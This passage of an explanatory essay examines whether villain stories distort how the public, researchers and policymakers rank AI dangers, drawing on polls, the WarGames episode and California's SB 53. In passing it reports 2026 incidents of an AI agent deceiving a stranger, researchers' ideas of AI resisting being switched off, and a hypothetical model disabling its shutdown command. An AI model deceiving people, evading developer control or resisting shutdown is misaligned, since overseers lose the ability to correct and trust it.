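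Some of those people may have chosen the first option anyway. A CBS News (2026) poll from May found that 65 percent of Americans expected AI to decrease the number of jobs, 78 percent thought AI companies wanted to replace workers, and 78 percent thought the companies wanted to gain power. Someone who holds these views may well count job loss as humans using AI to do harm. Research on conspiracy beliefs suggested this might happen, with people coming to see a process driven by competition as somebody's plan. The belief need not be paranoid, since companies that sell automation do want to replace some workers. The share of Americans who feel angry about AI also rose, from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). People are usually angry at somebody, and in Quinnipiac's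 September poll 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How the question changes the ranking

Fear of extinction from AI can look rare or widespread, depending on the question pollsters ask. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Of those voters, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues.

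| What people had to say | Poll | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 73% |
| The risk that AI destroys humanity is at least moderate | Politico, September | 63% |
| The risk is significant, or the outcome almost certain | Politico, September | 37% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | Jain, May and June | 27% |
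| AI is one of the two most important issues | Jain, May and June | 6% |

The surveys were done at different times with different groups, so the differences aren't all due to wording. But it would be odd if opinion had shifted by 46 points between June and September while views on everyday harm didn't change. People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as a parent may be about a child crossing the road. In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned. A respondent could read that question as asking how likely the outcome is, or how bad it would be.

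The last two rows distinguish how credible voters find the danger from how high a priority they give it. Most of the voters who thought extinction likely didn't count AI among their top two issues. That is strange for people convinced by a compelling story, and polls on climate change showed the same gap. Voters may think they can't do anything about the danger, or they may give pollsters an answer that doesn't affect how they act.

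How jobs, misuse and extinction rank also depends on the question format. AP-NORC let people rate each goal separately. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, so a threat with a villain rated about the same as one without. In the earlier Seismic Foundation test, which made people choose between messages, jobs ranked first and extinction last.

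Which danger ranks first also depends on which ones pollsters ask about. Balara (2026) reports an April Fox News poll that asked voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. The most said it hurts privacy (63 percent), followed by job creation (56 percent). When YouGov asked about technology in general, 84 percent were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on privacy, but 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though this was not the most common worry in the poll.

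Open-ended questions avoid the problem of prompting people with a list, because people have to name a danger themselves. They should also favour dangers that come to mind easily, such as those with a memorable villain. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (August 2025) found that Americans' main reason for calling AI unsafe was that it produces inaccurate information. When YouGov used an AI interviewer in Britain, 32 percent of people brought up misuse and online harms, such as scams and deepfakes, and 26 percent brought up ethics, fairness and social impact. Scams have a villain and inaccurate software doesn't, but people have met both in their own lives or heard about them from friends.

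Personal experience may also explain what people overlook. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans scenarios involving an imaginary chatbot. In one, somebody asks for recipes without nuts and gets one that contains them. In another, somebody asks about a current event and gets long passages from a paywalled newspaper article. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of earlier failures, such as developers collecting data they shouldn't have. Whether people could see a failure seems to have mattered more than whether anyone was to blame, since they noticed the made-up facts, which had no culprit, more than the data collection, for which a company was responsible.

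People can also know a villain story well without making it their main worry. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He then brought up *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it.

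### What AI researchers worry about

If the public is too afraid of rogue AI, we might expect people who know the technology to fear it less. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Their survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, placing some answers in more than one.

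| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of human oversight in decisions | 1.9% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

One respondent wrote that they worried about people using far more "stupid" AI, not about a machine like Skynet. O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3 percent figure for existential risk as a corrective to the danger's prominence in the media and policy.

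The figure is low partly because there were so many categories. Fears about alignment and control, superintelligence, and unspecified safety problems were each counted separately. Together with existential risk, they would make up to 11 percent of answers, slightly more than malicious use. Combining categories would also enlarge misuse, since fraud, manipulation and misinformation were counted separately too, and no single danger dominates either way.

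This 3 percent is not comparable to Quinnipiac's 73 percent, because the researchers could name only one worry, while the public could be concerned about any number of things. Researchers also answer very differently when asked how likely a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an earlier survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. A researcher can think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening.

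When the question formats are closer, the two groups give rather similar answers. Asked to select AI's negative effects from a list, both researchers and the British public most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Malicious use also ranked well ahead of existential risk among the researchers, much as human misuse ranked ahead of autonomous agents in Quinnipiac's poll. The groups differed more about benefits, with 9 percent of researchers and 28 percent of the British public saying that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

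Structural threats rank near the bottom of the table. Disempowerment and lack of human oversight, the two categories closest to the story of the bank, together account for at most 3 percent of answers. Overuse and uncritical use of AI, which could be early steps in the same process, account for about 3 percent each. If the public pays little attention to a gradual loss of human influence, so do researchers, who have less need to get their ideas about AI from films. Researchers may also find the danger hard to picture, or they may have considered it and think it minor.

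### Are researchers a fair baseline?

Only about 5 percent of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, and those who did may have had stronger views than those who didn't. More than three-quarters worked at universities or research organisations, although companies now build the most powerful systems. The survey also took place in 2024, before the incidents of 2026, so someone who dismissed rogue AI as science fiction then might answer differently after reading the institute's report.

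People who know how to build AI systems don't necessarily know the arguments about their dangers. Field asked 111 people with a background in machine learning how well they knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as just 21 percent, which can't be right if the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it.) The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

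Field concludes that explaining the concepts clearly would help to communicate the risk. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry could explain their familiarity with the concepts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship. A person may also have considered whether a machine would resist being switched off, and rejected the idea, without learning the term for it. The survey had a response rate of 10 percent and included only about ten safety researchers, so it can't settle the matter.

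Field's survey does describe the experts' disagreement well. It found two clusters of belief. People in one saw future AI as a tool that we can always turn off, and thought that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop their own drives, such as self-preservation. The experts therefore disagree about whether the villain in the story could exist, and averaging their answers would hide this. Even so, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

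For these reasons, expert opinion is a poor guide to exactly how afraid the public should be. It is somewhat more useful for judging how the public ranks its worries, and that comparison gives little support to the idea that stories of rogue machines have distorted the ranking.

### Story appeal or new evidence

If fear of rogue AI did rise in the autumn of 2026, a debunking argument depends on whether people were responding to a good story or to what they had learned about AI systems. The incidents provided evidence that had been scarce, because AI systems had done unwanted things to real organisations and strangers. But they were not evidence that a machine could defeat humanity, and the institute and Anthropic reported only slight damage.

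When polls show a jump in the share of people who think an AI disaster is likely, the jump can come from many modest and reasonable changes of mind. Suppose two people think incidents like these are three times as likely (an invented figure) in a world where AI will eventually escape human control as in one where it won't. If the first had put the chance of losing control at 5 percent, the odds go from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of about 14 percent. If the second had put it at 30 percent, it rises to 56 percent. The second person now calls the outcome likely and the first still doesn't, although both responded to the evidence in the same way.

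The existing polls can't separate the two explanations, but better data could. It would help if Quinnipiac repeated its question asking people to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents every few months. The incidents involved systems acting on their own, so people who were following the evidence should have become more likely to choose autonomous agents, while their fear of terrorists and fraudsters stayed about the same. People's reactions to reassuring news would be another test. OpenAI has since stopped giving its frontier training runs live internet access, and if people who learn about that become less afraid, they are probably paying attention to more than a story's plot.

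An experiment could measure the effect of how the story is told by giving two groups the same facts about the British test. One account would begin with a rogue agent that deceived a stranger, and the other with a test that staff had run without safeguards. A third group could read only the company leaders' warnings, which would help separate the influence of the events from the influence of the people who talked about them.

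Researchers could also interview the same people before and after the next incident and ask them what happened in it. Those who know that the model had internet access, that its safeguards were off and that no harm resulted have at least seen the evidence. If fear rises just as much among people who remember only that an AI "went rogue", the story probably explains much of the rise.

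## Films, expert statements and emails that reached policymakers

A story can change policy by reaching one person, if that person runs a government. It is often easy to confirm that a politician saw a film. Showing that the film influenced policy also requires evidence that the politician acted because of it, and some idea of what the government would have done otherwise. Few cases have records good enough to show this. The best documented one concerns a film from 1983.

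### Reagan watches WarGames

In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into a military computer by mistake and starts a simulated nuclear war. The computer keeps playing and nearly launches America's missiles. Lawrence Lasker, one of the two screenwriters, had known Ronald and Nancy Reagan since childhood from his parents' dinner parties. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he recalls spotting Nancy Reagan in a motorcade shortly before the release, signalling that he would call her, and arranging through her office for the president to see the film.

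Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday he met advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, Reagan put down his notes, described the plot in detail, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of computers and telecommunications.

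Kaplan relied on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The diary confirms the screening and a meeting with congressional leaders that Wednesday, but it is a log and doesn't record conversations word for word. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at Camp David, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan had asked almost the same question as soon as the film ended. Perhaps both Reagans asked it, or perhaps people retelling the story attributed one's question to the other.

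### What officials were already working on

Experts had been asking Reagan's question for at least 16 years. In 1967 Willis Ware warned in a conference paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and move around inside it. Ware was the head of computer science at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the air force. In a later paper for RAND, he recalled that the defence establishment had discussed computer security even earlier. According to Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the chief scientist of the ARPANET, the military network that preceded the internet, begged his superior not to add a security requirement. He said that adding one would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers.

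Ware also helped make the film seem plausible. Lasker and his co-writer doubted that a military computer could be reached by telephone, so they went to see him. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. So when Reagan asked his question, he was reacting to an expert's warning that had reached him through a film.

President Carter had already issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and in 1981 the Defense Department had set up a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Vessey could answer within a week because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA. Latham knew that the agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he assumed that other countries could do the same to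 the United States.

The 1984 directive began as a revision of Carter's 1977 policy. In a note attached to a September 1983 draft of the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a CIA official explained that a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a working group to rewrite the 1977 policy. The group first met on 29 August, almost twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The official didn't mention the film, but did warn that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. Carter's directive had not specifically addressed computers, according to a CIA comparison of the two texts.

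If the film influenced the directive, it was most likely in the inclusion of computers. But the NSA had its own reasons to want computers in the text. It had a new centre to run, and the draft would give its director authority over other agencies' systems, which the CIA opposed. Real break-ins were also in the news. That summer the FBI tracked down a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In November the director of the NSA told his staff that the "recent wave of publicity" made it a good time to reaffirm his commitment to computer security, which the agency had taken on as a mission two years earlier.

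So the film probably got a president interested in a subject that specialists already took seriously, and it may have sped up or widened a revision that was coming anyway. We can't tell from the surviving documents how the directive would have looked without the film. People who tell the anecdote often leave out the earlier policy work. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) goes straight from Vessey's answer to an overhaul of computer security at the Defense Department, without mentioning Carter's directive or the working group. The anecdote seems to have lost its technical details but kept its characters, as stories did in retelling experiments.

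The film's influence on Reagan also gives little support to a debunking argument. He may have asked his question because the plot gripped him, but the people who answered him had independent evidence. Even a far-fetched story can bring policy closer to the facts if it leads a policymaker to consult experts.

### Where the villains came in

*WarGames* has no real villain, since the boy means no harm and the computer has no grudge against anyone. Lasker told MEL Magazine that the film was meant to warn against taking humans "out of the loop" with nuclear weapons. The general in charge of the real command centre had told the writers he loved this message, because the Defense Department kept pressing him to remove people so that he could react faster. That pressure is close to a structural threat.

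The directive that Reagan signed, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), deals with interception and break-ins, and it names foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as the threats. The published text, from which censors removed at least one paragraph, does not address the film's warning about the danger of leaving decisions to a computer. Officials had good grounds for worrying about foreign spies, but they responded to a film about an accident with a policy against enemies.

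Congress didn't simply follow the film either. A House subcommittee held hearings in the autumn of 1983, and its report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), observed that the media consistently focused on hackers and other outsiders. The subcommittee concluded that the greatest threat came from people with authorised access, and it recommended stricter clearance procedures and more training. Here politicians noticed that a vivid culprit was getting too much attention and tried to correct for it. (An insider can be malicious too, so they were not replacing a danger that has a villain with one that has none.)

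Other members of Congress were writing laws against hackers. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, says that committees watched clips from *WarGames* in their hearings and treated the film as a realistic picture of the threat. The Milwaukee teenagers also figured in the debate. Congress passed the first federal laws against hacking in 1984, and these led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still in force.

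The directive itself did not last as long. In June 1985 a witness from GAO, Congress's auditing agency, told lawmakers that it was a positive step, broadly in line with the subcommittee's recommendations, according to the summary of *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985). But Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to giving a spy agency power over civilian computers, and Congress passed his bill to take that power away. Kaplan writes that the issue then disappeared from high-level politics. When intrusions became a serious problem a dozen years later, the threat shocked senior officials, even though a president had already signed a directive about it.

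It is even less clear that the film affected nuclear policy. The Washington Times (2018) linked Reagan's interest in it to his fear of an accidental launch, which he hoped a missile shield would guard against. But he had announced his plan for the shield in March 1983, more than two months before he saw the film. Weinberg says Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union long before, and denies that any film changed them.

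### A rogue AI at Camp David and killer drones in Geneva

Forty years later, President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. In the film, an AI system called the Entity sinks a submarine and manipulates governments. When Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, Reed told the Associated Press about the viewing and joked that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he would have found plenty more to worry about in the film.

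This is good evidence that the film reached Biden and some evidence that it bothered him, but it says almost nothing about policy. Reed also mentioned that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices, which concern misuse and need no rogue machine. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and by 21 July the White House had announced that it was preparing an executive order. Biden had met the heads of the leading AI companies in May. No provision of the order is traceable to the film, and no agency record of the kind that exists for *WarGames* has come to light. (The US vice president's remark that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, likewise establishes only that it reached him.)

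*Slaughterbots* (2017) was different because its makers wanted to change policy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from technology, produced the short film with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In the film, an executive presents palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire an explosive into the person's skull. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and students. The danger comes from people using machines that work as intended.

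Millions of people watched the film online, and its title became a common nickname for such weapons. But the diplomats who saw it were already meeting about autonomous weapons, so it didn't put the subject on their agenda, and no treaty followed in the next few years. The talks work by consensus, so any country that wants these weapons can block an agreement, even if its delegates found the film disturbing. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, criticised the plot in IEEE Spectrum, arguing that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for killing crowds and that defences against them existed. Russell and his colleagues published a reply. The exchange may have kept people talking about the film, but it also moved the discussion from whether machines should choose their targets to whether one particular scenario was realistic.

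### A sentence with famous signatures

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement has no characters or plot and doesn't explain how AI would kill anyone, but its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

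Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded within days by assuring the public that his government was looking at the issue carefully. On 7 June, eight days after the statement, the government announced that it would host a summit on AI safety. At Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, which ran the test of Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. No one has traced changes this large or lasting to *Mission: Impossible* or *Slaughterbots*.

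Given the timing, the statement may have mattered, but the same caution applies as with *WarGames*. Sunak had met the heads of the three companies on 24 May, six days before they signed. His government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, and it wanted Britain to have a leading role in the field. The release of ChatGPT had already brought AI to the attention of heads of government. The statement may have made it easier to justify a summit that was already under discussion.

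This case suggests that prestige can have the effect people usually credit to a good plot, even though it improved recall only slightly in the experiment with accents. Such deference isn't always a bias. A politician who can't judge the technical arguments has good reason to give weight to people who built the technology, while bearing in mind that some of them sell it.

The case doesn't prove that plots are unnecessary, though. The word "extinction" is threatening in itself, and most people who read the sentence had seen a film about a murderous machine, so they could imagine a villain that the sentence didn't mention. A politician could equally read it as a warning about engineered viruses. Many more people could sign because they didn't have to agree on how AI might cause extinction.

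### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Historical cases can't show what would have happened without the story. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, avoided this problem by running an experiment on politicians. In late 2021, they and an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, inviting them to an online seminar about AI that December.

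Chance determined which of six emails a legislator received. The emails used three approaches:

- A story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom police in Detroit detained because of a faulty facial recognition match.
- Expert information, with neutral facts and a fact sheet.
- Basic background about the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control.

Schiff and Schiff framed each approach in two ways. One stressed the economy and competition between countries, including the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the other stressed ethical and social effects. They then recorded whether recipients clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it.

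The stories raised engagement by 34 percent over the control and the expert information by 28 percent, according to the abstract of the resulting paper, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. Schiff and Schiff, who had registered their plan in advance, concluded that stories worked as well as facts even on such a technical subject. The economic and ethical frames also worked equally well, among both Democrats and Republicans. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more overall, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

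These percentages are relative to the control group. If 10 percent of that group had engaged (an invented figure), the shares would be 12.8 percent for expert information and 13.4 percent for stories. With about 2,400 recipients per approach, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.6 percentage points, so the gap is weak evidence that stories work better. The true difference could be anywhere from about 1.3 points in favour of expert information to 2.5 points in favour of stories. On these assumptions, the experiment rules out a huge advantage for either approach but not a moderate one.

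The comparison with the control has another weakness, because legislators who received the basic email had only an organisation's website to explore, while the others had a story or a fact sheet about AI. Some of the 30 percent rise may therefore reflect an interest in AI. The comparison between stories and facts is fairer because both emails offered something to read.

Schiff and Schiff sometimes call the stories "persuasive", but they measured engagement, which is closer to attention than to belief. A legislator may click on a story about a wrongful arrest because she doubts it, or an aide who handles her email may click out of curiosity. Nobody asked the recipients whether they thought AI was dangerous or wanted it regulated, and the results don't show how they later voted. A story can even attract attention while reducing agreement. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that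 stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

The experiment also didn't vary whether a story had a villain. The emails on competition with China had a rival in them, while the story of Robert Williams had a victim but nobody who set out to hurt him. Their equal success doesn't show that a culprit makes no difference, because the two frames also differed in subject, in who was at risk and in what a state legislator could do about it, and any of these differences could have hidden an effect. An arms race is also a structural threat, since each country may be acting defensively.

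State politicians may respond differently now than in 2021, when most of them had little experience of AI, ChatGPT didn't exist, and the parties had not taken clear sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a later study by Schiff, draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It starts from the concern that the early agreement between the parties might not last. Once a party has a position, a legislator may judge a story by which party it helps.

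### From the public to Congress

Stories can also reach politicians indirectly, when voters discuss them and politicians take up the subject. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public tweets on AI with tweets on the subject by members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. He used time-series models to test whether changes in one group's attention helped predict later changes in the other's. Public attention to AI tended to come before attention in Congress. But when he separated the topics, the public seemed to influence Congress only when it discussed AI's economic side. Public discussion of ethics was not followed by more discussion of ethics in Congress.

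This result is some evidence against the idea that frightening stories reach lawmakers by alarming the public, although Schiff sorted tweets by topic, not by whether they had a villain. In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), he concluded that experts had largely set the early American agenda on AI. If that is still true, policy may depend less on which stories succeed with the public than on which ones experts find convincing.

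## The dangers that security officials and state laws single out

Policymakers' survey rankings and laws show which dangers they take seriously more directly than the films they watch or the emails they open. If villain stories have shaped their views, policymakers should name hostile people and machines more often than dangers without a culprit, and write laws about the same threats. Two surveys of American officials and several recent laws partly fit this prediction, but each has other explanations.

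### Enemies first, except with nuclear weapons

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology think tank, surveyed 111 American specialists in fields such as defence, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy. Most (87 percent) worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

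Respondents ranked the three biggest threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, made the top three for 72 percent of them, and automated disinformation for 51 percent. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third place, at 39 percent each.

The security specialists' most common fear therefore has a human villain, as the public's did in Quinnipiac's poll. But nearly four in ten specialists also chose the gradual ceding of agency, which resembles the story of the bank and has no villain. At most 3 percent of AI researchers had named anything similar as their main worry. However, the researchers had to think of a single worry themselves, while the specialists chose three from a list, so much of the difference may come from seeing the danger written down.

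The pattern changed for the questions on nuclear weapons, which only respondents with relevant expertise answered. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's online summary, 62 percent counted mistaken or ambiguous warnings among the top risks of using AI in nuclear command. The same share chose automation bias under time pressure, when people short of time trust a machine's output too readily. In written answers, most feared nuclear use caused by an error or a misreading more than a deliberate attack.

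The whole group's leading concern about military AI, which 62 percent put in their top three, was that it would speed up decisions beyond what commanders can control. This danger also has no villain, much like the one posed by the railway timetables of 1914.

Expertise may explain why enemies came first in general but errors came first in nuclear command, since nuclear planners have long worried about false alarms. The wording may also matter, because a question about threats to national security makes people think of enemies, while one about adding AI to their own country's command system makes them think about what could go wrong inside it.

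Many respondents also considered loss of control likely. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. The online summary incorrectly presents the 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. Some respondents were thinking of a slower process than a machine escaping. One worried about "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". A high estimate therefore does not always reflect a belief in a villainous AI.

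The survey can't represent American security officials as a whole. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and participants' recommendations, and offered $150 to those who completed the survey. About 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so people who think AI is dangerous may be overrepresented. The answer options also appeared in a fixed order, which can favour options near the top. The project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which produced *Slaughterbots* and warns about uncontrollable AI, and this may have attracted people who share that fear. That is a reason to be cautious about the high estimates for loss of control, but it makes the finding that human misuse ranked first somewhat more convincing.

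Respondents answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, just before the first reports of that summer's loss-of-control incidents. Their answers could serve as a baseline if the institute repeats the survey.

### What local politicians expect

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They received 524 responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. With both waves combined, the harms officials expected from AI between 2025 and 2050 included the following.

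| Expected effect of AI | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Weaker data security | 64% |
| More political polarisation | 59% |
| A great-power war becomes more likely | 56% |
| Weaker US democracy | 53% |
| Fewer local jobs | 48% |

Most of these harms are diffuse, building up across a whole society without one decisive event. But they aren't all structural, because someone has to do the spying and some misinformation comes from people who want to deceive.

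The respondents' jobs may partly explain the contrast between the two surveys, but the surveys also differed in timing and method. A defence official studies hostile states for a living, while a county commissioner may spend an evening with residents who are furious about a false story they read online. However, the local officials rated a fixed list of effects that included neither terrorists using AI nor a system escaping control. They also said only whether AI would increase or decrease each item, which measures how credible they found each effect, while the security specialists ranked threats, which is closer to measuring priority. The security survey began almost three years after the local one ended, and it relied on personal contacts, while the local one used random samples.

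The results also overlap, since misinformation came second in both surveys. At most, the surveys suggest that people notice the dangers they encounter at work. A proper test would give both groups the same list and ask each person to choose three dangers.

Officials' jobs can't explain changes in their views over time. The share of local officials who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023, although both groups did the same kind of work. The arrival of ChatGPT and the coverage that followed probably caused the increase.

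Democratic and Republican officials expected similar harms from AI but differed more on regulation. In 2023, 84 percent of the Democrats and 68 percent of the Republicans thought the government should regulate AI. In the experiment on climate policy, Republicans who disliked the proposed remedy were less likely to believe in the problem. Among the officials, however, dislike of regulation seems to have had little effect on belief in AI's dangers.

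### California's definition of a catastrophe

People who answer surveys choose from somebody else's list, but legislators write their own. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish information about the models' risks and to report serious incidents. The largest of them must also publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". Under the definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a danger has to meet all of these conditions:

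1. It is foreseeable, and an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would contribute materially to the harm.
2. It would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage of over $1 billion.
3. The harm comes from "a single incident".
4. In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or it acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

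The law also excludes some dangers, such as those from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can easily find elsewhere.

The figure of 50 people is a matter of judgement. An earlier draft set it at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident matters more. Suppose a model's faulty advice seriously injures 50 people every week, in separate incidents. After a year it has injured 2,600 people, but no incident has passed the threshold. A lawyer might argue that all the injuries caused by one fault are a single incident, since the law doesn't define the word. The law also excludes a fall in the value of shares from damage to property, so a stock market crash caused by AI could wipe out far more than $1 billion without counting towards the property damage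 threshold.

The list of acts brings in a culprit, because deciding whether a model's unsupervised conduct qualifies means asking whether a human who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime. Murder requires malice, which can include a conscious disregard for life, and it is unclear how a court would look for malice in a machine. The list leaves out manslaughter, the usual charge when somebody kills through carelessness. The clause on evading control, however, depends only on what the system does. A model that disables its shutdown command to keep a website running would qualify even if nobody thinks it has a mind.

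Applying the conditions to the threats discussed so far, and to one industrial accident, gives the following results.

| Threat | Over 50 victims or $1 billion in one incident? | Listed act? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes and releases a virus | Yes | Yes, it evades control | Yes |
| Terrorists make a biological weapon with a chatbot's expert help | Yes | Yes, it helps with a weapon | Yes |
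| Criminals use AI to imitate relatives' voices | Hardly ever | No, humans direct the fraud | No |
| A model running a chemical plant misreads a sensor, and an explosion kills 60 people | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI for tracking missiles and submarines pushes two states into nuclear war | Yes | No | No |
| Hiring software disadvantages some applicants | No | No | No |
| AI replaces many workers | No | No | No |
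| Institutions slowly hand their decisions to software | No | No | No |

Both threats that the state laws clearly cover have a villain. Voice fraud has one too, but each case is too small to qualify. Disinformation, the security specialists' second-biggest worry, also has villains, but it seldom involves an act the laws list or a countable number of victims.

The chemical plant and the nuclear war are more informative because they are sudden and deadly enough to pass the threshold. The law still excludes them because the model does nothing resembling a crime or an escape. A state also has little power over how armies use AI, which is reason enough to exclude the nuclear case. That reason doesn't apply to the chemical plant, though California may have thought its existing industrial safety rules were sufficient.

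A company's plan doesn't have to cover dangers outside the definition, though other rules can still address them. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), contrasts the law's focus on catastrophe with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. CalMatters (2025) points out that the law also doesn't apply to the systems governments use to score people, which can get them refused services or accused of fraud.

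The definition could also affect which dangers get attention later. Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Such deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but other losses of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, which leaves out many incidents like those of 2026. The individual reports stay confidential, but from 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries. Officials will therefore accumulate evidence about deceptive models but none, under this law, about ministries that no longer understand their own budgets. In ten years, deception could look like the better documented danger partly because the law required companies to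 report it.

### New York borrows the wording

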